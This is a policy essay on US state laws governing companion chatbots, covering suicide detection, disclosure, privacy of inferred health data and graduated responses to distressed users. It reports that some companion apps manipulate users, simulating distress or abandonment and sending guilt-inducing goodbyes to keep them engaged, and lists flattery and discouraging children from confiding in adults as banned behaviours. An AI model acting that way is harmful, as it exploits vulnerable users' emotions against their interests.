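By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer those users to help. California and New York have since added stricter laws for minors.

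| Law | In force | Detection | Reporting | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Now | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | None | That the user is not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so that the user gets a referral | Yearly from July 2027: number of referrals, and the protocols used | That the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person might be misled |
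| Oregon's SB 1546 | 2027 | The same, with further intervention if the thoughts continue | Yearly: number of referrals, protocols and use of clinical practice | That the user is talking to an AI |
| California's Adam's Law, for minors | Mostly July 2027 | A response to any credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | Independent audits, with summaries for the attorney general | Repeated notices that it is an AI, and a public child safety policy |
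| New York's 2026 law, for minors | January 2027 | Nothing new beyond checking age | None | Nothing new, but it bans 12 kinds of feature |

New York's older law is the most explicit about detection. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for "detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* requires the notices at the start and every three hours. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

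The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" but doesn't define them. Clinicians' established methods mostly involve asking questions, as with the Columbia scale, whereas a chatbot company will usually scan what people volunteer. The annual reports required by the bill may also be hard to interpret. They must include the number of referrals and no personal information, but they don't have to include the number of users, so a rise in referrals could mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector.

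Some states require companies to do more than refer users to a crisis line. Oregon requires them to use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot responds if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis line's details. Colorado and Georgia also require a plan for repeated or severe signs. Washington's protocols must cover eating disorders, and its law requires hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

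The laws described here restrict the chatbot's behavior, and none requires a company to detect dependence in the user. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* mentions a ban on simulating distress or abandonment to stop someone from leaving, tactics close to those De Freitas and colleagues found in five popular apps. Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, has the longest list of restrictions. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, flattering excessively, or discouraging the child from taking a health or safety concern to an appropriate adult (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

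Most of these are signs in the chatbot's replies that recur in the lawsuits and chat logs. A company can comply largely by testing and filtering replies, without building a psychological profile of any child. Session length is a poor way to identify a child in trouble, but the default time limits in Adam's Law, one hour per session and two hours a day, apply to every child and so don't require a profile either.

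It is hard to know which users are children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. The second option collects less data, but adults who want a romantic companion would lose it. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, so Eichen and Leong expect it to include some general assistants as well as companion apps. They also note that Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for minors, such as a break reminder every three hours. The repeal takes effect in January 2027 and most of the replacements in July, which appears to leave a six-month gap. SB 243's suicide protocol still applies throughout.

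New York's second law may make warning signs harder to detect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists 12 banned features, including the use of information about a minor's health or well-being that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. This prevents a companion from exploiting what a child confided last week, but it may also prevent the chatbot from connecting a girl's remark about self-harm on Monday with an ambiguous goodbye on Wednesday. California also turns long-term memory off by default for children, but exempts information necessary for the child's safety. New York's text has no such exemption, and it is unclear whether the ban covers a separate safety system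 that never influences the conversation.

The same law bans questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the minor wrote. A monthly check-in, one of the gentlest ways to learn about a user's life offline, could therefore be unlawful with minors. New York's attorney general can issue regulations that might clarify both points.

### How privacy law treats inferred health data

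A detector that labels someone as possibly suicidal creates health information that the person may never have stated. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that SB 243 may lead companies to process and retain sensitive mental-health data, in tension with their existing privacy obligations.

The seriousness of this tension varies by jurisdiction. The European Union's data protection law forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, so it would probably cover a depression score based on someone's late-night messages. Washington State's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm, and generally requires consent unless the company needs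 the data to provide what the customer asked for. From 2027, companies there will have to reconcile this requirement with a duty to look for eating disorders. The main US medical privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover most companion apps, because they are not healthcare providers, insurers or contractors for either.

Adam's Law deals with the problem partly by limiting what companies may do with the data. They can't sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot, and may use it only for purposes such as providing the service, protecting safety and complying with the law. But after a serious self-harm alert to a parent, they must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The Raines had to search their son's devices to find out what happened. These records could help a family in their position, but would be exceptionally damaging if they leaked.

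New York takes the opposite approach with age checks. Companies must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare before January.

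### Whether companies should monitor at all

The argument for monitoring starts with the conversations companies already hold. OpenAI's software was already scoring Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, so he had lost his privacy and, according to his parents, got no protection in return. It is hard to defend scoring a boy's messages for danger and then doing nothing when the score is high. A company that profits when people confide in its chatbot also has a stronger duty to them than a telephone network has to its callers, because the chatbot writes half the conversation.

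Critics of monitoring reply that storing a message to answer it is different from searching it for signs of illness. The search creates a new record that a breach or court order could expose. Nguyen and colleagues worry that companies might keep these signals as lasting profiles or use them to increase engagement. A list of users who can't bring themselves to leave would be valuable to marketers, and the manipulative messages some companion apps send when users say goodbye suggest that some companies would be tempted to use it.

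Monitoring may also change what people are willing to write. Some users tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell other people. If they stop because they expect an alert, the detector will miss them and the chatbot won't be able to suggest a doctor. It is uncertain how many would stop. In opposing New York's bill, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that strict limits could push minors toward foreign or underground companion services. This was a prediction from a group lobbying for its members, but teenagers who want a romantic chatbot do have other places to look.

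The last objection is about who decides what counts as a problem. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern "overreliance" can carry assumptions about how people should find support and intimacy. A housebound man who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening may have no better option, and a warning that he should see more friends would be useless and possibly insulting. Clinicians partly avoid this mistake by asking whether the person is worse off, which a detector that flags affection doesn't measure.

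On present evidence, a company has good reason to scan for explicit suicidal statements and to check its own chatbot's replies. It has much less reason to keep ongoing records of which users seem attached, because tools for detecting attachment would be wrong too often and nobody has shown that signs of attachment in chat logs predict harm. If users want to track their own patterns, the data can stay on their devices. Adults who want somebody to step in can choose that in advance, as they do when they name a trusted contact.

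### Graduated responses

Nguyen and colleagues suggest gentle responses matched to the user's behavior. If a user repeatedly defers to the chatbot, it could ask for their own view before giving advice, or offer several possibilities instead of one answer. If a user describes the chatbot as the only one who understands them, it could encourage other sources of support. For the woman who cancelled her visit, the full range might look like this:

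| Response | When it would be appropriate | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot stops judging her sister and asks what she would like to happen on Sunday | Always | Nobody |
| It asks what she thinks before it advises her | She keeps handing it decisions about her family | Nobody |
| The app shows her how often she has chatted after midnight and offers to set a limit | Her use has changed noticeably over several weeks | Only she does |
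| The chatbot suggests a particular friend, a doctor or a crisis line | She mentions distress that isn't passing, or any suicidal thoughts | Only she does, unless the company counts referrals |
| A trained reviewer reads the relevant messages | She seems to be in serious danger | Company staff |
| The company alerts her trusted contact, or emergency services if her life is in immediate danger | The reviewer agrees that the danger is serious, or delay could kill her | Someone outside the company |

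Dependence alone would justify the gentler responses but never a human reviewer or a call to her family.

Even gentle responses can upset users. Nguyen and colleagues read the conversations of companion-app users, one of whom became more upset when her chatbot encouraged therapy, because it reminded her that she couldn't afford any. Suggesting a free service would have been better. The researchers also propose reminding distressed users that a companion's personality or memory may change. If a user is already afraid of losing the chatbot, that reminder could cause the distress it is meant to prevent, so it should probably come at the start of the relationship rather than during a crisis.

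Alerting someone outside the chat is riskiest when that person is part of the problem. Adam's Law gives companies two ways to respond to an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. They can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and they must tell the child. Or they can connect the child directly to 988, the US crisis line. A company will seldom know whether a parent is violent. If the child has written anything that suggests it, the crisis line is the safer choice.
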